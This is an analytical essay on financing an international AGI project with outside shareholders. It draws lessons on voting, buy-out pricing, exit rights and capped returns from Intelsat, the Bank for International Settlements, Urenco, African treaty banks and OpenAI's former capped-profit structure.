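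With that majority Comsat could pass ordinary decisions alone once enough other members were present. Fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, charges and large contracts, required 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. Britain had 8.4 votes, and France and West Germany had 6.1 each. If 60 days passed without a decision on certain of these matters, such as budget items and launches for the first global network, the required margin dropped to 8.5, which Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The European members, with 30.5 votes, could therefore delay such a decision for two months by voting together, but could not stop it if those three sided with the Americans. No group could decide an important matter against the United States, because the other members together had fewer votes. In practice the committee made most decisions unanimously.

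The Europeans accepted this because the agreement was temporary. Everybody expected America's technical lead to shrink, and the United States was willing to lose influence later if it could choose the satellites at the start. Its influence fell from 1973, when no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes and the others shared any excess equally. The board had roughly twenty governors, plus up to five for regional groups of small members. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. Forty per cent was enough for the United States to block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. An Assembly in which each state had one vote considered general policy and treaty amendments.

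A 1964 clause worth copying required any permanent arrangement to "safeguard the investment made by signatories", so members who paid early knew that a renegotiation could take away their votes but not their money.

### Why the members privatised it, and what they received

Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite links for more than a decade. By 1987 it had more than 100 member states and revenues of 519 million dollars, of which 82 per cent came from permanent voice and data circuits. But annual growth in those circuits had fallen from about 25 per cent in 1980 to 7 per cent. Fibre-optic cables were about to cross the Atlantic and Pacific, on the routes that carried most of Intelsat's traffic. Johnson calculated that the first transatlantic cable could carry all the voice traffic forecast between the United States and Western Europe for 1990. A private American rival, Pan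 American Satellite (PanAmSat), launched its first satellite in June 1988.

Intelsat could not cut prices only on the routes where it faced competition. Its treaty required it to charge every user of a given service the same price, which in practice meant averaging the cost of busy and quiet routes. When competition pushed prices down between rich countries, they fell for poor countries as well. MacAskill and Hadshar give this as one of two main reasons developed countries stopped supporting the organisation. The other was the end of the Cold War, which left the United States with less reason to use satellite services to win over developing countries.

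In *Privatization of Satellite Cooperatives*, the telecommunications scholar Rob Frieden (1996) explains that by the mid-1990s Intelsat's managers and its competitors both wanted privatisation, for opposite reasons. The managers wanted to be free of price averaging and slow decisions by committee. The competitors wanted Intelsat to lose its tax exemption and legal immunity, and preferably to be broken into smaller companies. Frieden doubted that either side would look after ordinary telephone service in poor countries. PanAmSat, a private competitor, earned 116.2 million dollars in 1995, but only 2.14 million of it came from telephone calls.

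In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and most of its other assets to a new company, Intelsat, Ltd., and its investors exchanged their investment shares for a proportional number of shares in the company. In 2004 a group of investment funds agreed to buy the company for 18.75 dollars a share. The trade publication Converge Digest put the total at about 5 billion dollars, including 2 billion of debt, which leaves roughly 3 billion for the shareholders. An investor with a tenth of the company would have received about 300 million. Under the treaty, that investor could only have sold its stake to other members at book value. Investors gained the prospect of selling their shares freely when intergovernmental control ended.

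When Intelsat was privatised, a small treaty body, now called ITSO, survived to make sure that the company went on serving poor and remote countries, but it has had trouble doing so. The company funds ITSO under a contract signed at privatisation, which left the amount to be negotiated "in good faith". In *DG Contribution to ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025), ITSO complains that Intelsat ignored the agreed formula and chose a much lower figure. The member states also kept rights over certain orbital positions and radio frequencies, which they call their Common Heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) lists several positions that they have since lost. In one case, the national authority responsible asked for the registration to be cancelled four days before stronger protection came into force. These are one side's accounts of a dispute, but they suggest that if governments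 ever sell a joint lab and leave a public body to enforce its safety duties, that body's budget should not depend on negotiating with the company it supervises.

### MacAskill's proposal for AGI

MacAskill returned to the model in January 2026 with a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by the research organisation Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. MacAskill calls the note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

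The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent together. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that train no frontier models without permission and attack no member. Half of this would be divided equally among them and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, as each new training run needed money. All shareholders would receive profits, but only countries would vote.

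If countries in good standing receive the reserved tenth free, the other holders must pay for the whole project but own only 90 per cent of the equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost 1 trillion dollars by the end of the decade. On that basis, the United States would pay about 578 billion, the other founders 167 billion, and the buyers of the remaining 23 per cent about 256 billion. These buyers would supply 25.6 per cent of the capital and receive 23 per cent of the profits. Their contribution would be more than twice the 107 billion dollars that Anthropic raised around its record share sale.

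Voting shares would be proportional to equity. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These decisions would include when to deploy a model, which company should develop it, when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and whether to amend the treaty.

Selling shares without votes changes this balance because it reduces the total number of votes. If companies buy *x* of the 23 percentage points, only 100 − *x* points carry votes, and the American share of the votes is 52 / (100 − *x*). With *x* = 22, that is 52/78, exactly two thirds. If companies buy all 23 points, it is 67.5 per cent, and the United States could take every major decision alone, including changing the treaty.

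The draft also leaves unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent would carry votes. Seats on the board would go only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the *investment*, and most holders of the reserved shares would have invested nothing. If those shares do not carry votes, the United States would reach two thirds of the votes much sooner.

| Points companies hold | US votes if the reserved 10% votes | US votes if it does not |
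|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 57.8% | 65.0% |
| 12 | 59.1% | 66.7% |
| 22 | 66.7% | 76.5% |
| 23 | 67.5% | 77.6% |

Unsold shares would have the same effect if they carry no vote. Since the 23 points would go on sale in stages, the United States could begin with 67.5 per cent of the vote and stay at or above two thirds until other countries had bought more than one point. The members might choose the developer and set the rules for the first models in those early years.

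MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two thirds of the founding members, six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. Any four founders could therefore block one, whatever their shares. The draft treaty at the end of the same note leaves this condition out and requires only two thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight, but under the draft as written, the project's partners could lose their only check on the United States just because companies had bought shares.

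The negotiators of 1964 had a rule that would avoid the problem. The largest member had to find a set number of votes from others, rather than reach a fraction of the total. If the AGI treaty required 12.5 points beyond the largest shareholder's, the United States would always need its partners' support, however many shares companies held. Another remedy is to count the two thirds against all equity, including non-voting shares. The United States would then need 14.7 more points. With companies holding 23, the other countries would have only 25, so opponents with 10.4 of them could block anything. That would protect the allies but risk frequent deadlock.

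Companies could also influence the balance of votes without voting themselves. The draft does not specify whether their shares would gain votes when sold to a government. If they did, companies holding 23 points could sell 10 of them to Japan and cut the American share of the votes from 67.5 to 59.8 per cent. Both the American and Japanese governments would therefore have reason to court the companies. The members could prevent this by requiring their approval for every transfer or by keeping the shares permanently non-voting.

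### Would investors buy the shares?

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the founding agreements opened for signature. Its members were mostly the bodies that ran their countries' international telephone links, so most of its investors were also its customers. A joint lab could copy this by tying each member's stake to the computing or model access it buys, which would give the lab dependable revenue. This arrangement would not attract pension funds, though, because they have little use for the product.

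Intelsat's members were captive customers, but Johnson found that their yearly estimates of their own future traffic had "a striking tendency to overestimate" growth. Outside investors in a joint lab would be wise to ask for signed purchase contracts instead of members' forecasts.

Intelsat's near-monopoly mattered more. Intelsat set its charges high enough to recover its costs plus a return, which works only if customers cannot buy the same service for less elsewhere. AI developers lack that protection, because falling training costs let rivals undercut a lab that is still recovering what it spent on last year's model. MacAskill and Hadshar put the AI market at over 600 billion dollars, against about 23 billion for satellite communications, and argue that such large gains should make agreement easier. But an intergovernmental venture would have to compete for that money with many existing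 suppliers.

MacAskill's answer is to create a monopoly by treaty. Members would ban the training of any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission, and countries not in good standing would be cut out of trade in AI. This would make the shares far more attractive, but their value would depend almost entirely on the ban. The United States would have to restrain its own leading companies. The project would hire one or more of them to build its models, but the others would lose their main business. The organisation could lower the threshold as training became more efficient, but each reduction would affect more companies and create more opposition. A lab without the United States could not offer investors such a monopoly.

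Intelsat's experience suggests that the protection would not last indefinitely. Its members promised not to cause it "significant" economic harm when they authorised other satellite systems. Yet regional systems were competing with it in the 1980s, and in 1988 PanAmSat passed the required consultation. Ten years of protection would be ample for an investor in short-lived AI chips, but an investor who paid for a share of AGI's long-run profits would be counting on governments to keep a promise for much longer than Intelsat's members did.

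Intelsat provides almost no evidence on how shareholders react when governments hold back a profitable product for safety reasons. It existed to offer the same service to everyone, so investors and governments both gained from more traffic, and it did not have to decide whether a satellite was too dangerous to switch on. An AGI project would have to make that decision about every model. The United States, with 52 per cent of the profits, would share the cost of a delay, but an unreleased model could also give it military advantages that other shareholders would not get.

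Buyers would also risk having the terms change after they invested. MacAskill's treaty, like that of 1964, would be temporary, and members would have to agree permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The renegotiation would probably come just as profits began. The draft has no equivalent of the 1964 clause that protected earlier investments, and shareholders without votes would have no formal say in the new terms.

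## What happened when other treaty bodies took outside shareholders?

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) had non-voting private shareholders for seventy years, then bought them all out in 2001, some against their will. Two German energy companies that part-own Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company founded under a treaty, have been trying to sell their stakes for more than twenty years. Several African development banks sell voting shares to private investors, and some borrowers and creditors now question whether such banks deserve the privileges of a public lender.

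### The Bank for International Settlements

Governments founded the BIS by treaty in January 1930 to manage Germany's First World War reparations and to help central banks work together. Private investors came in because some central banks could not afford their shares. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2002), the first ruling in the later dispute, explains that the founders let any subscriber resell its shares to the public. Some or all of the American, French and Belgian shares passed into private hands, and investors traded them in Paris and Zurich. Each country's central bank, or a body it named, still cast the votes for all the shares the country had originally taken, including those in private hands.

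Private shareholders in the BIS had the same claim as central banks to dividends, and to the bank's assets if it closed. But the central banks decided how much profit to pay out, and nobody could sell a share without the consent of both the BIS and the central bank concerned. These restrictions lowered the shares' market price, which by the BIS's own account was 75 per cent below their portion of its net assets (what it owned minus what it owed).

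The BIS had long wanted to remove these investors. Its president considered a buy-out in 1936 but apparently received advice that the statutes did not allow it. An internal memorandum of 1998 gave two reasons for trying again. Private shareholders limited the bank's freedom to decide how to use its profits, and their presence had hurt its negotiations with several countries over tax exemption and legal immunity. By 2000 private shareholders held 72,648 of 529,165 shares, or 13.73 per cent.

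The central banks held every vote, according to the BIS's *Shares withdrawal*, and on 8 January 2001 they unanimously changed the statutes to exclude private shareholders. The BIS paid those shareholders 16,000 Swiss francs a share, which was 95 to 155 per cent above the market price, depending on which country had issued the share.

Three claimants went to a tribunal in The Hague: Horst Reineccius; First Eagle, an American investment fund with 9,110 shares; and Pierre Mathieu, together with a horse-show society from the French town of La Châtre that had owned a single share. The tribunal found the buy-out lawful because the central banks had followed the amendment procedure and had a public purpose, but it held that the BIS had to pay proper compensation for the shares.

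The statutes contained no rule for pricing a forced sale, so the two sides argued over methods. J.P. Morgan, advising the BIS, had proposed deductions because the shares had no votes and were hard to sell. The tribunal rejected both deductions because every share carried an equal right to the assets. It held that the private shareholders were entitled to the formula the BIS had used since 1969 to price new shares for central banks, which was each share's portion of net assets less 30 per cent. The 30 per cent was meant to allow for the losses of a liquidation.

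The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award* (2003) put the BIS's net assets at 33,936 francs a share, plus 318 francs a share for its buildings and their contents, which were worth 168 million francs. It took 30 per cent off the total of 34,254, leaving 23,978, so the BIS owed 7,978 francs a share more than it had paid. With interest, the extra payment was 9,052.90 francs a share. The BIS (2003) promised it to all former private shareholders, including those who had not sued, for a total of about 658 million francs.

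Before interest, the shareholders received about 50 per cent more than the BIS had offered and roughly three to four times the last market price. But the 30 per cent deduction left the central banks with nearly 750 million francs of assets that would have gone to the private shareholders in a full proportionate payout.

First Eagle also had to bring its claim to arbitration, because anyone who bought BIS shares accepted the statutes and their arbitration clause. It had sued in the United States first, and the tribunal made it repay the BIS's American legal costs of 587,413 dollars. But the tribunal made the BIS pay the whole cost of the arbitration, since an equal split would have kept small shareholders from bringing a claim at all. No tribunal was sitting when the dispute began, so governments appointed one under a procedure they had agreed in 1930.

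A joint lab could copy the BIS's procedure but not its pricing formula. The BIS holds mostly financial assets, and its accounts show their value fairly accurately. A lab's value lies in its models, its staff and its expected income. Suppose investors put 10 billion euros into a lab, which spends 6 billion on chips and 4 billion on salaries and electricity. Four years later the chips are worn out and the lab's accounts show almost no net assets, even if its latest model earns 3 billion a year. Under the BIS formula, or under Intelsat's rule of trading shares at book value, the investors would get close to nothing.

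The BIS also no longer needed private money by 2001. But a lab that raises a new round for every training run could not treat one group of shareholders harshly without discouraging the next group from investing.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco's shareholders can vote, but not on its most sensitive technology. The company enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, machines that can produce fuel for power stations or, run differently, material for nuclear weapons. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop them jointly. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each own a third of the shares through holding companies, and the German energy companies E.ON and RWE each own a sixth. Only the German third is therefore outside capital, and the German government owns no shares.

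The owners appoint a board, which runs the business and answers to them. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises exports, secrecy, safeguards against military misuse, transfers of technology and changes of ownership. It has no part in daily operations. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that the committee decides everything by consensus, so each government has a veto whether or not it owns shares.

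A separate business, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), holds the centrifuge designs and develops and makes the machines. Urenco and a French nuclear company, now called Orano, have each owned half of it since 2006. Another treaty, signed in Cardiff in 2005, put the protection of ETC's secrets under a committee of four governments, on which shareholders have no seat. Urenco's newer plants are in principle "black boxes", meaning that even the company running them cannot see how the machines inside work, with a few exceptions for regulators and construction staff.

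Private owners have caused little trouble over secrecy. Hibbs and Rengifo report that the German companies had not challenged the governments' authority over it since at least the mid-1990s. The serious leaks came through theft. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge know-how from the Netherlands, and Pakistan, Libya and Iran later used it in secret nuclear programmes. Limiting what shareholders may see does not stop theft by an employee or a spy.

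#### Why nobody could sell

By 2013 the German companies had wanted to sell for over a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to give up nuclear power had made them more determined. That year Britain decided to sell as well, to reduce its debt, and the Netherlands agreed in principle to follow. Hibbs and Rengifo put the company's possible market value at around 15 billion dollars. In 2014, according to a Reuters report reproduced by the WISE Uranium Project, the owners planned to test the market for a sale that might bring in up to 10 billion euros, and expected interest from France's Areva, Japan's Toshiba and several private equity firms.

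The Dutch government would sell only if the three governments kept extensive powers. They would approve each new shareholder and the size of its stake, and could take away its voting rights. They would also oversee new enrichment contracts and the hiring of directors, and could dismiss directors for endangering security. Other shareholders and would-be buyers told the Dutch government that nobody would want the company on those terms.

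The treaty already gave the governments control of the technology, but the Dutch needed much more, partly because the governments had been relying on their shares as well as on the treaty. According to a letter to the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2016), a new law was necessary because the Netherlands would be left as a minority public shareholder if Britain sold. The plan, described in another Tweede Kamer paper (2016), combined a Dutch law with a new corporate structure in which the German and British authorities would hold a special share with public-interest powers.

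The three governments agreed on this plan in the summer of 2016, after about three years of talks. FinanzNachrichten's *Umbau scheitert an RWE und E.ON* reports that E.ON and RWE refused it that October, saying they could not accept a structure that would reduce Urenco's value and make a sale almost impossible. In June 2017 the Dutch economics minister told parliament, in the Tweede Kamer's *Deelnemingenbeleid rijksoverheid* (2017), that the bill could not go forward without the two companies. Members of the Dutch Socialist Party complained that one private party could now block a change that three countries had agreed on.

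E.ON and RWE had a veto because the governments could not rewrite Urenco's structure without the other shareholders' agreement. The two companies had no power over the centrifuge designs. If the three states had taken the special share in 1971, before any private company stood to lose by it, E.ON and RWE would not have had that veto, and they would have known what they were buying.

#### The submarine request

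In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to help it make reactor fuel for defence purposes again. British nuclear submarines run on uranium enriched to weapons grade. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) points out that the Treaty of Almelo bars the joint company from making such uranium for weapons, but not for submarine engines. The treaty also does not prevent Britain from building a separate military plant with the same centrifuges.

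Neither of the governments' committees has an explicit power to refuse Britain the machines. The partners could still stop the supply through ETC's ordinary corporate votes, in which Germany, the Netherlands or France could instruct its representatives. The Panel expects them to agree to the supply, and the Dutch government has told its parliament that Urenco is obliged to cooperate. Share ownership matters more than the treaty here, and the German government owns no shares. The Panel suggests that this may be one reason the German government has been silent.

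In November 2026, Germany's draft budget gained a new item of 4 billion euros for buying shares in energy companies. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte* (2026) reports that the government plans to buy E.ON's and RWE's shares in Urenco, although no ministry has confirmed it. The companies reportedly want to leave partly because Urenco is doing more military work. Realtid's *Tysklands energiplan*, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, adds that Britain asked Berlin to step in and that the purchase is meant to prevent an American takeover. 24 Ore's *Gjermania planifikon të blejë aksionet e RWE dhe E.ON në Urenco*, citing Reuters, reports that the deal is unlikely to be final before mid-2027.

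If the whole 4 billion euros is the price, E.ON and RWE will each receive about 2 billion, a little more than their share of the 10 billion that the 2014 market test might have brought. They have hardly lost money, since they kept their stake in a profitable business in the meantime. But they will have waited almost 25 years to exit, and their buyer would be a government with its own reasons for wanting the shares.

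Urenco is still the closest precedent for keeping investors away from dangerous technology, and a lab could similarly put its model weights and training methods in a separate company that only governments supervise. This separation would be harder to maintain at a lab because customers use the model itself and may misuse it or train a cheaper copy on its answers, whereas a power station that buys enriched uranium learns nothing about the centrifuge. Urenco's governmental committee can also leave almost all ordinary sales to the board. At a lab, whether to sell access to a new model would be both a security decision and the most important commercial decision of the year, so a committee that controlled the technology would also control most of the investors' income.

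### African treaty banks

The African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank) gives private shareholders a say in the bank, which the BIS never did. African governments and institutions set it up by treaty in 1993 to finance trade, and it now has four classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| A | African governments, central banks and public institutions |
| B | African commercial banks and other African investors |
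| C | Investors from outside Africa, including banks and export-credit agencies |
| D | Any investor |

Holders of class A, B and C shares elect directors. The governments keep the most influence because class A has the most shares. Class D is meant to reach a wider public, and investors can buy receipts for these shares on the Mauritius stock exchange.

The Trade and Development Bank, which lends mainly in eastern and southern Africa, reserves its class A shares for states and public institutions. They pay a fifth of the price up front and promise to pay the rest if the bank cannot meet its debts. Pension funds, insurers and other institutions buy class B shares, which they pay for in full, and a newer class C raises money for climate projects. The Africa Finance Corporation, founded in 2007 to finance infrastructure, was majority privately owned at first. The Central Bank of Nigeria held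 a little over 40 per cent, and commercial banks, mostly Nigerian, held much of the rest.

Outside shareholders supplied capital that governments were not providing, and they have received dividends. Trouble started when borrowing countries ran out of money. Lenders such as the World Bank have preferred creditor status, which means that a state unable to pay everyone keeps repaying these lenders in full while its other creditors take losses. For most of them this status is a custom, which lasts as long as the other creditors accept it.

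They resist because exempting some lenders increases the losses of the others. Suppose a country owes 10 billion dollars and needs to cancel 3 billion. If every lender shares the loss, each gives up 30 per cent. If lenders owed 2 billion are exempt, the others must give up 37.5 per cent.

Zambia defaulted in 2020 and Ghana in 2022. Both owed money to Afreximbank, and Ghana's debt was about 750 million dollars. In 2025 the two governments indicated that they would renegotiate these loans along with their other debts. Afreximbank replied that its founding treaty, which its member states had signed, protected it from losses on the loans. Critics answered that the bank lends on close to commercial terms and pays dividends to private shareholders, so it should take losses as a commercial bank would.

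In June 2025 the rating agency Fitch lowered Afreximbank's credit rating to one step above "junk". Fitch counted the bank's loans to Ghana, Zambia and South Sudan as non-performing, which brought bad loans to 7.1 per cent of the total, about three times the bank's own figure. The African Peer Review Mechanism, an African Union body, objected that Fitch had misunderstood the treaty. In January 2026 Fitch lowered the rating to junk, soon after Afreximbank ended its contract with the agency.

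Private ownership does not settle the legal question, since a treaty can protect a bank whoever owns its shares. But it gave borrowers and rival creditors an argument against the special protection the bank had when the investors bought their shares. Private shareholders had similarly weakened the BIS's position when it negotiated its immunities. A weaker rating raises a bank's borrowing costs and so reduces the profits from which it pays dividends.

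A lab would not lend to governments, so it would not face this dispute in the same form. But it might want other privileges, such as tax exemption, immunity from lawsuits, or priority for electricity and scarce chips, and competitors would ask why a company with private shareholders should have them. A development bank earns interest from its first loans, while a lab may spend for years before it earns anything. Pension funds that accept class B shares in a bank might not buy the same kind of share in a lab.

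### What to fix before the first share is sold

None of these bodies lost control by taking private money. The BIS had investors for seventy years without giving them votes, and Afreximbank gave its investors votes but not a majority. The disputes were about price, exit and legal protection, which the founders had not fully settled.

A price rule for a lab would have to work even when the lab's assets are worth little on paper. One option is to let governments buy out the investors at any time for the higher of an independent valuation and a guaranteed minimum, such as the sum invested plus 8 per cent a year. On 10 billion euros, that minimum would be about 13.6 billion after four years. The valuer would need instructions to ignore losses caused by the governments' own decisions. Otherwise the governments could ban sales of the lab's best model and then buy the shares cheaply. The investors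 will also want the right to demand the minimum, which would make it a guarantee by the treasuries and expensive if the lab fails.

Investors who want to exit also need a buyer. The governments will want to approve every new shareholder, as the Dutch did, and each refusal makes the shares harder to sell. To compensate, they could promise to find another buyer within a year of refusing one, or to buy the stake themselves at the agreed price. Germany may now do this voluntarily for Urenco's shareholders, but E.ON and RWE could not have counted on it. State investors may need such a promise too. Iran's stake in the French-led enrichment company Eurodif became the subject of a long dispute.

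National courts may have no power over a treaty body, even when an investor has a claim against it. The BIS's arbitration clause gave its private shareholders another place to bring their claims, and the tribunal's willingness to rule against the bank on price probably did more for the bank's credibility than another clause could have. But the shareholders won only money and could not get their shares back. Money would be poor compensation for a fund that bought into a joint lab for early access to its models rather than for dividends.

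## How do capped returns work, and do they last?

The BIS had to buy out its private shareholders without a price agreed in advance. A capped return partly avoids this problem by fixing at the outset the most an investor can ever receive. The investor buys something close to a share, but the public owner keeps any returns above the cap. OpenAI raised money this way from 2019, then replaced its caps with ordinary shares in October 2025, when it needed far more capital than it had expected.

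### The order of payment

Capped returns depend on a waterfall, the order in which a venture pays those with claims on its income. Suppose outside investors put 10 billion euros into a joint lab, member governments put in 15 billion, and the investors accept a cap of 5 times their money. After paying its staff, suppliers and lenders, the lab pays the investors its first 50 billion of surplus, of which 10 billion returns their capital and 40 billion is profit. Any surplus beyond that goes to the governments.

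| Total the lab pays out | Capped investors | Governments | Investors with an ordinary 40% stake instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8 billion | €8 billion | nothing | €3.2 billion |
| €30 billion | €30 billion | nothing | €12 billion |
| €125 billion | €50 billion | €75 billion | €50 billion |
| €500 billion | €50 billion | €450 billion | €200 billion |

The capped investors do better than ordinary shareholders until the lab has paid out 125 billion, and worse after that. The governments recover none of their 15 billion until the investors have received 50 billion. The governments could instead ask to split every payment 60 to 40 with the investors from the start, but the investors would then be no better off than ordinary shareholders in any outcome, and would want a higher cap.

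A cap can be a multiple of the investment, as here, or a yearly rate of return. Ten times the investment is a return of 58 per cent a year if it is paid after five years, but only 12 per cent if it is paid after twenty. Investors with a fixed multiple therefore lose from any delay, including a pause for safety tests. Under a yearly rate, the sum owed to them keeps growing while they wait, and the governments bear the cost of the delay.

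### How high the cap must be

An investor who could earn 15 per cent a year elsewhere would turn 1 euro into 3.06 euros in eight years. A capped investment has to match that on average, counting the cases where it fails. If the lab succeeds with probability *p* and then pays the full cap, and pays nothing when it fails, the investor breaks even when

cap multiple = (1 + *r*)ᵀ / *p*

where *r* is the required yearly return and T the number of years. With a 20 per cent chance of success, the cap must be 3.06 / 0.2, or about 15 times the investment. If the governments guarantee the principal, the investor gets 1 euro back in the other 80 per cent of cases, so the cap needs to supply only 3.06 − 0.8 on average. Dividing by 0.2 gives about 11 times.

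| Chance of success | Break-even cap | With guaranteed principal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times | 5 times |
| 20% | 15 times | 11 times |
| 10% | 31 times | 22 times |
| 5% | 61 times | 42 times |

An investor paid 15 times the original investment after eight years earns 40 per cent a year, which would look extravagant in a newspaper after the lab had succeeded. The average return across all such investments would be only 15 per cent a year, because four out of five would have returned nothing.

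The guarantee saves governments money only if investors accept a lower return because they can no longer lose their capital. If investors still expect 15 per cent, a guarantee on 50 billion euros lowers the payment on success by 200 billion, which saves 40 billion on average at a 20 per cent chance of success. But it also costs the treasuries 50 billion in the 80 per cent of cases where the lab fails, which averages 40 billion and cancels the saving.

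The size of the investment matters as much as the multiple. OpenAI's first capped round raised a little over 100 million dollars, so even a 100-fold cap limited payouts to about 10 billion. A joint lab that raised 50 billion euros with a 15-fold cap would owe its investors 750 billion before the governments received anything. A lower cap would leave more for the public but would not attract investors who put the chance of success at one in five. Governments can avoid this trade-off only by making success more likely, for example by promising to buy the lab's services, or by raising outside money later, when the risk has fallen.

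Caps reduce investors' returns most when those returns depend on rare, very large wins. For example, a fund might put 1 million euros into each of 100 young companies and wait eight years. If 65 return nothing, 25 return 2 million each, nine return 10 million each and one returns 170 million, the fund ends with 310 million, a yearly return of a little over 15 per cent. A cap of 20 times the investment affects only one company, yet it cuts the total to 160 million and the yearly return to 6 per cent. If 90 of the companies had instead returned 3.4 million each, the uncapped total would have been nearly the same, and the cap would not have reduced it. Most venture investors hold portfolios of the first kind, and they buy into companies like frontier labs in the hope of the one large win.

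### OpenAI's caps

OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by its nonprofit parent. Investors and employees would share in the profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor. It limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds, as the risk fell. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and only directors without one could vote on payouts to investors.

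The cap multiples fell after the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of that round and that later investors would have different caps. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. The actual terms came out in May 2026, at the trial of OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes a January 2023 Microsoft memo that put the company's target return at $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about 7 times.

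But Microsoft's cap would also rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20 per cent a year until OpenAI had paid it. GeekWire reports that this could roughly double the capped return within four years. An investor who needs 15 per cent a year gains by waiting if the cap grows by 20 per cent. The 2023 terms therefore limited Microsoft's return only if OpenAI paid out early or grew very fast.

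The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars, and The Next Web reports that its target was 2 billion, the full 100 times its investment. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that OpenAI had to make 275 billion dollars to meet every holder's target. The nonprofit's own target was 6.08 billion, or 2.2 per cent of the total, based on intellectual property valued at 60.8 million. Its real stake was whatever remained after everyone else had been paid, and Schizer said that each 20 per cent increase for investors reduced that remainder.

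### Why OpenAI gave them up

OpenAI (2024) explained that in 2019 it had expected to need about 10 billion dollars to build AGI. Large companies were now investing hundreds of billions, and at that scale investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman added that the cap had made sense when it seemed one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has little reason to accept a cap, and a joint lab would face the same competition from OpenAI and Anthropic.

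According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, investors in the two most recent rounds also reportedly had a contractual right to reclaim 26.6 billion dollars if OpenAI did not shed its nonprofit's controls by set deadlines. Employees had reason to want the caps removed too, since the caps also applied to them. The *Harvard Law Review*'s chapter *Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI start-ups must watch everyone they pay in equity, not only ordinary stockholders, because they depend heavily on scarce talent and large technology companies.

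On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation whose owners all hold ordinary stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists 26 per cent for the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 27 per cent for Microsoft, and 47 per cent for other investors and current and former employees. The Foundation's stake was worth about 130 billion dollars. Microsoft (2025) valued its own at about 135 billion, well above the 92 billion it had been promised in 2023, and its returns now have no upper limit.

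The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17 per cent a year. The warrant restores a little of the caps' effect by raising the public share in the most extreme outcomes. OpenAI has not published how many shares the warrant covers.

The table estimates what the nonprofit would receive under the old and new terms. It assumes that all holders share payments in proportion to their targets until OpenAI has met them, and that the yearly increase applied to everyone. It leaves out the warrant and everyone who invested after the 2023 agreement.

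| Total OpenAI pays out | 2023 terms, no increases | 2023 terms, after four increases of 20% | Ordinary 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $31 billion | $7 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $231 billion | $11 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $731 billion | $442 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, and much worse if it becomes the most valuable company in history. Critics cared most about the second case. thezvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely's estimate, based on the economist Anton Korinek's models, that AGI could make OpenAI worth 30.9 trillion dollars. Microsoft would have received less than 1 per cent of that under the old caps, but would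 receive over 8 trillion dollars with its new 27 per cent stake.

The critics are right that the nonprofit sold the part of its claim that mattered most to its mission. It is harder to judge whether it sold for too little, because the old claim was worth so much only if OpenAI could make very large profits under terms that new investors were refusing. The nonprofit also could not easily spend a claim that paid last. After the caps were removed, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced an initial 25-billion-dollar commitment to health research and protection against AI risks.

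### What the attorneys general protected

OpenAI could not make the change freely, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities there and both made the nonprofit's control a condition of their consent. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit holds Class N shares that let it alone appoint the company's directors, and OpenAI needs the nonprofit's written approval to create almost any other stock that votes on directors. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control.

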